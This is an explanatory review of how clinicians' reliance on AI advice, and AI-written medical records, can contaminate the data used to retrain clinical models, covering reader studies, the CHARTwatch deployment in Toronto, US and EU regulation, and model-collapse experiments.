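In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. Each group had three readers, so the unchanged result among very experienced readers could be due to chance.

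### Physicians using language models

Language models explain their answers, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points.

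That difference is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, accuracy on the flawed cases fell by about 37 points, which gives a *p* of about 0.37. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model. Among those who did, *p* would be closer to 0.5. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

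In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered on their own, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources and could change theirs. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. On the 48 occasions when the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician switched 17 times, a switching rate *p* of 0.35.

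In the same counts, the physicians' answers before they saw the model's were wrong in 44 of the 92 decisions where the model was wrong (48%), but in only 27% of those where it was right. Doctors and models tend to fail on the same difficult questions, so a doctor's review removes fewer of a model's errors than the doctor's overall accuracy suggests, and more scepticism towards the model would not fix this.

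The table gives *p* for each of these experiments.

| Cases the model got wrong | Wrong without AI | Wrong with AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, missed cancers | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% | 0.18–0.31 |
| Chest X-rays, false alarms | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% | 0.60–0.71 |
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers | 36.7% | 76.7% | 0.63 |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced readers | 40.0% | 53.3% | 0.22 |
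| Brain scans, very experienced readers | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | Not measured | 80.2% | 0.60 |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced readers | Not measured | 75.2% | 0.57 |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | Not measured | 54.5% | 0.37 |
| Dermatology questions | 48% | 66% | 0.35 |
| Written cases, AI-trained doctors | Not measured | Not reported | About 0.37 |

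### How the measured rates compare with the simulations

None of these groups came near the blind trust (*p* = 1) in Adam and colleagues' worst case, and several fell below the range of 0.5 to 0.9 that the same paper used for partial trust. If clinicians followed 35% of the model's 200 errors in the example of 1,000 scans and made no other errors, the record would contain 70 wrong labels.

In the version of the example where only false alarms change labels, a copy of the old model looks more accurate than a perfect model once more than 56% of false alarms change the label. Inexperienced readers of mammograms and brain scans exceeded that level, while very experienced readers stayed below it. A hospital where junior doctors write most of the labels could therefore have a much stronger feedback loop than one where specialists do, even with the same software.

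An average *p* also doesn't show which errors get through. Chanda and colleagues found that when physicians thought a cited passage supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they did so in 2 of 25. The two values of *p* are 0.65 and 0.08. This fits the suspicion that real clinicians, unlike the simulated ones, mostly let a model's subtler errors through. The numbers are small, and physicians judged the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have found support because they had already decided to agree.

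Another common measure, the share of all assisted readings in which a clinician switches from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one, gives much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of the assisted readings, an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side along with the AI. Earlier studies in other specialties found 6% to 11%. But the 7% is a share of all assisted readings, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side for one image in five, the same count would be 35% of the readings where it was wrong. Some experts would also have changed their estimate on a second look without AI.

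### When patients' outcomes contradict the model

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting a wrong model once they see how its patients fare. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants who said they were practising physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether that patient had recovered.

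In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

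In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest, and rated the drug 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. The average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show that untreated patients recovered just as often.

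These results show how a wrong classification can lead to data that seem to confirm it. At the treatment rates of the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and about 48% of the others would recover. A developer who retrained on recovery alone would conclude that the classification had been right. Comparing only treated patients would expose the mistake, because 70% of them recovered in both groups. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, so recovery data alone would contradict the classification. But a new model trained with the physicians' opinions as labels would learn the old classification in both experiments.

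Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have behaved sensibly, because they knew nothing about the disease and had no other information about the patients. Physicians also normally work with classifications that others have tested, and nobody told these physicians whether the AI was experimental. The researchers recruited them online and could not verify that they were doctors. No group worked without AI labels, so the experiments cannot show how accurately physicians would have judged the drug without them. In the first experiment, neither general attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of this system predicted whom the physicians treated, so trust in AI does not explain the result.

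### Advice that changes a decision without replacing it

A model's advice may also influence clinicians who don't copy it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases of sepsis. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and a panel of five experts had scored every option in advance. Physicians without AI chose the treatment the AI system recommended 8.0% of the time, and those shown it as a single recommendation chose it 26.8% of the time, which gives a *p* of 0.20. Physicians who saw the recommendation were not significantly more likely to adopt it when it was good than when it was poor.

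Even so, these physicians chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, many chose a plan slightly different from the recommended one, such as one with a little more or less fluid, and these plans were usually much better. Unaided physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47.1% of decisions, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

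A model's recommendation can change a doctor's treatment decision even when the doctor rejects it, and this influence is harder to trace in retraining data than copied recommendations are. A hospital that logged whether doctors accepted each recommendation would record these cases as rejections. If the developer then assumed the model had not influenced any decision logged as a rejection, some of its influence would remain in the training set.

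When the label is a number, partial influence may do less damage. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that the AI's prediction had nearly as much weight in a pathologist's final figure as the pathologist's own earlier estimate. Suppose a model overestimates the share of tumour cells by 8 points, while pathologists alone are right on average. If their final figures fall halfway between the model's estimates and their own, their labels are 4 points too high. A model trained only on those labels is wrong by 4 points, and its successor by 2. The error halves with each update, though labels made without the AI would have removed it at once. The AI's prediction had more weight under time pressure, which would slow the correction.

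### Advice that clinicians ignore

Doctors also disregard good advice. In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The doctors with the model gained only 2 of those 16 points, roughly as if they had followed it one time in eight.

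Ignored advice doesn't benefit patients, but it keeps the training data cleaner. If a doctor ignores a false alarm, the patient's label stays correct. If a doctor ignores a correct alert, the patient has the same outcome as without the model, and the next version can learn from it. Differences in how often doctors follow the model may therefore explain why the retraining loop does little damage in one hospital and a lot in another.

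The dermatology experiment allows a rough estimate of Vaid and colleagues' effective intervention rate. The model was right in 644 decisions. The physician already had the right answer in 473 of them and adopted the model's answer in 110 of the other 171, so the model improved 17% of the decisions it got right. If correct alerts on a ward changed care equally often, and the new treatment prevented the outcome in three patients out of ten, the effective intervention rate would be about 0.05, the lowest rate above zero in Vaid and colleagues' retraining experiment. Much of a model's correct advice matches what doctors already intend to do. When Sivaraman and colleagues applied their sepsis system to past patients, its recommendations matched the original doctors' choices in 67.6% of decisions about fluids and 90.5% of decisions about blood-pressure drugs.

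### Whether clinicians lose skill

All these calculations treat the clinician's own ability as fixed, but using AI may reduce it. Budzyń and colleagues raised this concern in 2025 with an observational study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before and after the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after.

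Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. The study did not assign doctors at random to use the software, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

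The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the software away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may decline during use and recover afterwards.

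Evidence about trainees is more favourable to AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study was a retrospective comparison of six doctors, and the two groups could have differed in other ways.

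The Polish situation matters most for retraining because a hospital that collects new labels is still using its model. Some of its doctors may read certain cases without AI to provide clean labels, but they will have worked with it the rest of the week. If their skill declines, those labels will be worse than the ones from before deployment, even though they are independent of the model.

### The reviewer as a source of labels

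A clinician who agrees with a model may have copied its answer, so only corrections are certain to add information the model did not supply. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 patients with a disease, and clinicians accept its answer without checking 35% of the time. They examine 13 of the 20 themselves, and if they can detect 90% of cases alone, they correct about 12. If their detection rate falls by a fifth, as it did for adenomas in Poland, they correct about 9. If they also accept the model's answer without checking 60% of the time, as inexperienced mammogram readers did (*p* = 0.60), they correct fewer than 6. The next version of the model then has about half as many corrections to learn from.

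Clinicians' corrections are usually useful for retraining. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right in 76 of them. Agreement is less informative. Once the radiologists could see the AI's output, their agreement score with one another rose from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Better reading may account for some of the rise, but readers who follow the same output also agree. A developer who takes a second reader's agreement as proof that a label is right could therefore be counting the model's influence twice.

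A reader's confidence can also come from the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reconsidered mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their rating, the AI had often drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Retraining that gives more weight to labels from confident readers would give more weight to such cases.

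Doctors and regulators disagree about whether clinicians should supervise AI at all. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. Medical Economics describes a more radical essay in *JAMA*, which argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors working with AI. Some of the experiments support this. Physicians in the dermatology study did no better with the model than the model did alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. The sepsis experiment is evidence against it, since physicians there did much better than the system's advice, which was poor on difficult cases, where a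 reviewer is most useful.

The essay's argument is about the accuracy of today's decisions. If a hospital removed the reviewer and kept using its records as labels, every model error would become a label, as in Adam and colleagues' worst case. This would matter less where the label comes from a biopsy or later follow-up. Where the label is a judgement, a reviewer who doesn't improve average accuracy may still be the only person who can correct the labels used to train the next version.

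### From a reading session to a ward

The experiments differ from hospital work in ways that could raise or lower *p*. In the mammography study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Readers who see that many errors may become suspicious, whereas a ward doctor whose model has been right for months may stop checking. But study participants know that a mistake will not hurt a patient, and researchers often choose difficult cases. Ward doctors can also examine the patient, read earlier notes, ask a colleague or wait for another test.

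Time pressure did not make the pathologists reverse correct judgements more often, but it made them rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger when they were wrong. A study session presents one question at a time, so it cannot reproduce the stream of alerts that a nurse on a busy shift learns to dismiss. A low *p* on such a ward could mean that staff were checking the alerts carefully or that they had stopped reading them.

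Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, some specialists received a chatbot's report on each patient. A classifier trained to distinguish their notes from those of doctors without reports did little better than guessing, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. This is good evidence that the specialists were not copying the reports wholesale. But the researchers had not planted errors in the reports, so the trial did not measure *p*, and a comparison of whole notes could easily miss an occasional wrong diagnosis taken from the chatbot.

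## What has been measured in hospitals, and what the rules allow

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has tried to measure how often alerts from one of its own models change what happens to patients, which reading sessions and written cases cannot show. Researchers there used the result to estimate what retraining would do. The model, CHARTwatch, has run on the hospital's medical wards since October 2020. It predicts which patients will die in hospital or need a transfer to intensive care, and alerts staff when a patient's risk becomes high.

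### What changed after CHARTwatch went live

Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) summarises the clinical evaluation that Verma and colleagues published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. They compared 9,626 patients from the 43 months before CHARTWatch alerts began with 4,023 patients from the 19 months afterwards. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, a reduction they estimated at 26%. Among the 4,023 patients, that is about 64 deaths instead of 84.

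The model may not account for all 20. According to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the study compared the medical wards before and after the launch and used specialist wards without alerts for comparison. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so another change on the medical wards during the same months could explain part of the fall.

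The alerts also seem to have changed what staff recorded. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* summarises a 2025 study of the same deployment by Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, which found that staff recorded vital signs more often and gave more antibiotics after the launch. CHARTwatch calculates risk from more than 100 items in the record and their changes over time, so new training data could differ from the old in its inputs as well as its outcomes. The share of patients whom the model rated high-risk also fell, from 17% (1,656 of 9,626) to 12% (482 of 4,023). The later patients may have been healthier, or staff may have treated some of them before their scores reached the threshold.

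The most striking change was among patients experiencing homelessness. The share who received a new code status order, which specifies whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% before the launch to 27.5% afterwards. The hospital's alert procedure calls for staff to discuss goals of care with high-risk patients, which probably explains the increase.

These conversations could change how a death is labeled without preventing it. If a patient chooses palliative care after an alert and then dies, the death no longer counts as non-palliative. Some of the 26% reduction could have come from this, and a model trained to predict non-palliative deaths would learn to underestimate such patients' risk.

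### One hundred alerts

In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts. They surveyed clinicians in real time, then reviewed the patients' charts to see what staff had done, from examining the patient to giving urgent medication. The work appears to exist only as a poster. Two of the researchers, Adam and Goldenberg, also worked on the error-amplification simulations.

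Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with further clinical action. An expected alert probably changes little, because the clinician was already worried about the patient. This matters for the labels because Ansari and colleagues define intervention frequency in their simulation as the added chance of treatment after an alert. Treatment that the patient would have received anyway was already in the data before deployment.

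Colacci and colleagues used the survey and charts to choose a realistic effective intervention rate, and of the rates they simulated, 0.1 was closest to what they had observed. At that rate, if every prevented outcome came from the 30 alerts that clinicians agreed with, and correct alerts were spread evenly across the three groups, about one in three of those alerts would have had to work. A rate of 0.1 is twice the 0.05 that the dermatology experiment suggested.

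A figure based on 100 alerts is imprecise. Even if all 100 were correct, a rate of 10% would have a confidence interval of about 5% to 18%, and the interval is wider if some were false alarms. The rate also depends on judgement, because nobody can observe whether a patient who recovered would have deteriorated without the alert.

The mortality figures suggest a higher effective intervention rate. If CHARTwatch flags 70% of the patients who would die, as the poster's main simulations assume, it would have flagged about 59 of the 84 patients expected to die. Preventing 20 of those 59 deaths would take a rate of about 0.34.

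The two estimates can both be right, because the model predicts death or a transfer to intensive care. If an alert gets a patient to intensive care in time to survive, it has prevented a death, but the label is still positive because the patient was transferred. The combined label therefore keeps some of the model's successes from being labeled negative in the training data. It can also introduce errors, because an alert could lead a doctor to transfer a patient who would have been fine on the ward, and the false alarm would then be labeled positive.

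### What retraining would cost

Colacci and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with effective intervention rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and also varied the model type, retraining frequency and sensitivity. For CHARTwatch, they estimate that any one retraining would lower AUROC by less than 0.02, but that the losses would add up over time.

The share of outcomes that disappear from the record is the model's recall multiplied by the effective intervention rate. With a recall of 0.7 and a rate of 0.1, 7 in every 100 outcomes disappear. At the same intervention rate, a model with higher recall removes more outcomes. At a rate of 0.35, which the poster used to compare levels of recall, a model with a recall of 0.25 removes about 9 outcomes in 100 and one with a recall of 0.75 removes about 26.

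If the hospital retrained every year and lost the full 2 points each time, an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.70 in five years. The real loss would probably be smaller, because performance in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues roughly levelled off after one or two rounds of retraining. A hospital that trained only on recent records could not count on the same levelling off.

The poster also tests a repair: removing every patient who had an alert but no outcome before retraining. Colacci and colleagues conclude that it may help. In the 1,000-patient example with a rate of 0.1, the repair removes 188 patients, of whom the model saved only 8. The other 180 were false alarms with correct labels. The 72 flagged patients who remain all died, so a flag looks like certain death in the new records. The hospital where every false alarm was fatal had the same pattern in its records. Older data would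 dilute the effect, and the AUROC would barely change, so a developer who used this repair would also need to check calibration.

### Why the estimate is smaller than the simulated losses

In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, one round of retraining cut the AUROC by 8 points at an effective intervention rate of 0.05, half the rate at St. Michael's. Neglect probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the simulation, 1% of the low-risk patients who would otherwise have lived died of neglect, whereas Colacci and colleagues describe only outcomes that alerts prevent.

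The Toronto mortality figures allow a rough test of that 1%. CHARTwatch did not rate 3,541 of the 4,023 patients as high-risk. If neglect had killed 1% of them, about 35 more patients would have died, raising the expected deaths from 84 to 119. Only 64 died, so the alerts would have had to prevent 55 of the 59 deaths that the model could have flagged, which is not credible. Neglect on this scale may still occur in intensive care, where the simulation took place and many more patients are close to death.

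A smaller amount of neglect is possible at St. Michael's. Nurses there used the risk information to decide whom to monitor and how to assign patients. A nurse at another hospital in the same network told Unity Health Toronto that she puts high-risk patients ahead of stable ones. The survey of 100 alerts could not detect neglect, because neglected patients never trigger an alert.

The second experiment by Vaid and colleagues supports this explanation. Neglect had a much smaller role there, and a kidney model's successes changed 185 of 1,074 mortality labels (17%) before a hospital trained a new mortality model on them. The AUROC fell by 3 points, which is consistent with a loss of under 2 points when 7% of outcomes disappear.

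The AUROC may also understate the damage. In the journal version of the same experiment, the new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Ward staff would notice the extra false alarms sooner than a change in how the model ranks patients.

The Toronto estimate could also be too low because the rates that Colacci and colleagues varied describe changes in outcomes, but the deployment also changed how often staff measured patients and which drugs they gave. If more frequent measurement used to mean that a nurse was worried and now often means that CHARTwatch sent an alert, retraining will change the weight the model gives it.

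### How often hospitals update their models

Hospitals can suffer these losses only if they retrain their models, and published evidence suggests that few do. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies published between 2010 and the start of 2024 that described prognostic models in clinical use. It found 56 models in 37 publications. Developers had updated seven of the models (13%), which came from only four publications.

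| What the model predicts | Models | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream infection in children with cancer | 2 | Removed predictors |
| Death or readmission | 3 | Recalibration |
| Return of an irregular heartbeat after a procedure | 1 | Recalibration |
| Discharge from hospital | 1 | Not reported |

None of the reported updates was a full retraining on new records. Only one model's developers said how long they waited before updating it, which was two years. The true share of updated models could be higher, because a hospital may publish an account of a model's launch but not its later changes. The review excluded diagnostic models, so it does not cover most imaging software.

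Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to match the recorded frequency of the outcome. It is often a cautious choice because it needs little data and normally keeps patients in the same order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. But successful treatment lowers the recorded frequency, so recalibrated scores can understate the risk without treatment. In the example of patients with a 0.40 risk, treatment halves the death rate, so recalibration would halve the score and doctors would stop treating them. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would not detect this problem.

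Pressure to update is likely to grow. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found performance declining over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets from several fields. The review warns that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse. It treats retraining as one option after the cause has been investigated, and recommends that every update include a plan for returning to the previous version. Feedback loops are another reason to keep the old version, since a hospital that deletes it cannot compare the two.

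### Why no failure is on record

There appears to be no published case of a deployed clinical model that got worse because its developers retrained it on AI-influenced data. This would be good evidence of safety if hospitals retrained models often and tested the results carefully, but neither practice seems common.

Many models may also be safe because they have little effect. Balcarcel and colleagues note that few prognostic models for intensive care have improved outcomes that matter to patients, despite extensive research. A model that doesn't change outcomes doesn't change the outcome labels either. CHARTwatch is at greater risk because its alerts seem to work, so the absence of failures among weaker tools is little evidence that it is safe.

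A loss of the size estimated for CHARTwatch would also be hard to detect. If a hospital measured an AUROC of 0.80 on the 4,023 patients from the deployment period, using the 64 deaths as the outcome, the margin of error would be about ±0.07 by a standard formula. If transfers to intensive care brought the number of outcomes to 300, the margin would be about ±0.03, still more than the estimated loss from one retraining. Comparing the old and new versions on the same patients would be more precise, but the hospital would have to keep both versions running and would need labels that neither had influenced.

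Few hospitals seem to study clinical AI once it is in use. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies or reports on clinical AI after development. Some followed systems in live use, while others tested monitoring methods or examined how hospitals organise oversight. The evidence from live use came mostly from high-income countries and leaned towards radiology. The review highlights problems including signs of automation bias, extra workload and tools that did not fit the way staff worked. El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search vendors' documents or hospitals' internal reports, so companies may know more than they have published.

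Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the model after launch. Some may have had one and left it out of their papers.

Official advice has a similar gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications that guide the development and evaluation of such tools and found that none suggested involving health professionals in preparing the data or in surveillance after launch. Clinicians can say which records reflect their own judgement and which they accepted from the AI, but developers cannot tell this from the records alone.

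*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how Mayo Clinic built monitoring for Control Tower, a model the clinic has used since 2018. The paper notes that other publications usually acknowledge the difficulties of long-term maintenance without describing how anyone handled them.

### What US rules allow

Many medical AI products are locked, meaning the model stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. There seems to be no published count of these products. A new version can still learn from decisions the old one influenced if the manufacturer trains it on records from hospitals that used the old one.

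Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get some changes approved in advance. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, which the law firm Foley & Lardner summarises in *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and a further final version in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, set out the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan once, with the application to sell the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers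 without applying again, but that other significant changes still need a new submission.

These plans make retraining easier, so the validation method becomes the main safeguard against a feedback loop. Suppose a plan allows a yearly update whenever the new version makes fewer errors than the old one on recent patients. If every false alarm ended in death, as in the 1,000-patient example, a copy of the old model would have a lower measured error rate than a perfect one. Under the plan, the manufacturer would approve the copy and reject the better model without FDA review. A manufacturer could prevent this by committing in the plan to test every update on patients whose care the model had not influenced.

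The guidance does not oblige a manufacturer to do so. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. The plans also apply only to products for which a company seeks FDA authorisation, and a risk score that a hospital builds for its own wards may never go through that process.

### The European duty on feedback loops

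Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, directly addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that keep learning once they are on sale or in use. Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

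The wording fits a system that updates itself while in use. It is less clear whether the wording covers a locked model that the manufacturer retrains once a year and releases as a new version, although the new version learns from the same AI-influenced records. None of the updates reported for the systems in the review by Saelmans and colleagues resembles continuous learning.

The reference to biased outputs is a second limitation. It fits error amplification, which starts with a wrong prediction. But when a correct alert saves a patient, the output was accurate, and the patient's record now looks like that of someone who was never in danger. A regulator could decide that the retrained model's underestimate of risk is a bias and therefore covered, but the text does not settle this.

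Another sentence in the same paragraph requires every high-risk system, whether or not it learns, to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. This could cover a clinician who accepts a wrong answer, or two models on one ward that make each other's predictions out of date.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the EU AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk when the EU's medical device rules require an independent body to assess it, as they do for most AI devices. The European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which the device rules would take precedence, but the final compromise kept both sets of requirements.

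The duty has not yet taken effect for these devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems in products that sectoral laws already regulate, including medical devices. The previous date was 2 August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that the amendment clarifies a grace period for some systems that reach the market before the new rules apply.

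The duty could also change before August 2028. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where the device rules already protect patients equally well, so the Commission may have to decide whether those rules deal adequately with feedback loops. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. If the EU adopts it as proposed, Article 15(4) in its current form may never apply to medical devices.

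## Experiments on training from AI-written medical records

A model that predicts death or reads an X-ray changes one answer in a patient's file, but language models can write much of the rest. Some draft X-ray reports or discharge instructions. Others, known as ambient scribes, turn a recording of the consultation into a draft note, which the clinician edits and signs. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had already deployed generative AI. A model later trained on such notes is trained on the draft's wording, omissions and mistakes along with whatever the clinician added.

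He and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which all the training text came from the previous model and nobody had checked it.

### Training each model on the last one's output

He and colleagues started with a general-purpose model and trained it on real clinical records. This model, generation 0, produced as many artificial records as there were real ones. To make generation 1, they went back to the original general-purpose model and trained it only on the artificial records. They repeated this up to generation 4. Because every generation had the same starting point, any decline had to come from the data and not from longer training. The experiments produced more than 800,000 artificial records and images.

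| Task | Real records | Change by generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write radiology reports | 216,307 | Different words in use fell from 12,078 to about 200 |
| Write general clinical notes | 790 | Different medical terms fell from 656 to 222 |
| Write glaucoma records | 1,000 | Terms for types of glaucoma fell by 78.5% |
| Write discharge instructions from diagnoses and drug lists | 9,464 | Useful instructions fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words |
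| Write reports from chest X-rays | 9,781 | The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9% |
| Generate chest X-rays | 5,534 | Male patients rose from 53% to 70% |

By generation 4, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the radiology reports, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart still did. The glaucoma records came from a larger and newer model, and their vocabulary more than tripled because the model added irrelevant words. A developer who monitored only vocabulary size would have thought that model was improving.

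The X-ray reports are the closest of these tasks to hospital practice, because every generation received real images and only the reports it learned from were artificial. The average detection rate across five dangerous findings still fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings when a dangerous one was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

Some of the figures for individual findings are unreliable. He and colleagues report that by generation 4, 95% of reports called the X-ray normal and 95% identified a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). This is probably because of how they counted detections. A program searched for the name of each finding and ignored it if a negation appeared in the previous 30 characters. In a stock sentence such as "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" is too far from the last item, so the program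 would count a collapsed lung as detected. This could also explain why the detection rate for collapsed lungs fell only to 30%, while the rates for the other findings fell below 10%.

Artificial images also made poor training data for diagnosis. He and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 artificial ones, then tested both on real X-rays. The classifiers trained on artificial X-rays had a lower AUROC for most conditions, by 0.13 for lung lesions and 0.08 for fractures. Adding 4,000 artificial images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently help.

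### Why rare findings disappear first

Suppose 1% of real reports mention a broken rib, and a model learns this frequency exactly. The model generates text one word at a time, and developers usually choose settings that favour likely words. In their experiments on repairs, He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which raises each word's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a single word decides whether a report mentions the broken rib, the chance of a mention falls from 1% to 0.14%. About 7 of 5,000 generated reports would then mention a broken rib, instead of 50.

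The next model learns a frequency of 0.14%, and the same setting reduces it to less than 0.01%, or fewer than one report in 5,000. Once the training set has no examples of the finding, nothing in the loop can bring it back. Common findings become more common, so one that appears in 60% of real reports would rise to 64% and then to 70%.

He and colleagues also limited the choice at each step to the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. When one wording has a 99% chance, the alternative therefore never appears. Some findings also disappear by chance, whatever the settings. If one report in 5,000 mentions a finding, a random sample of 5,000 reports has a 37% chance of missing it.

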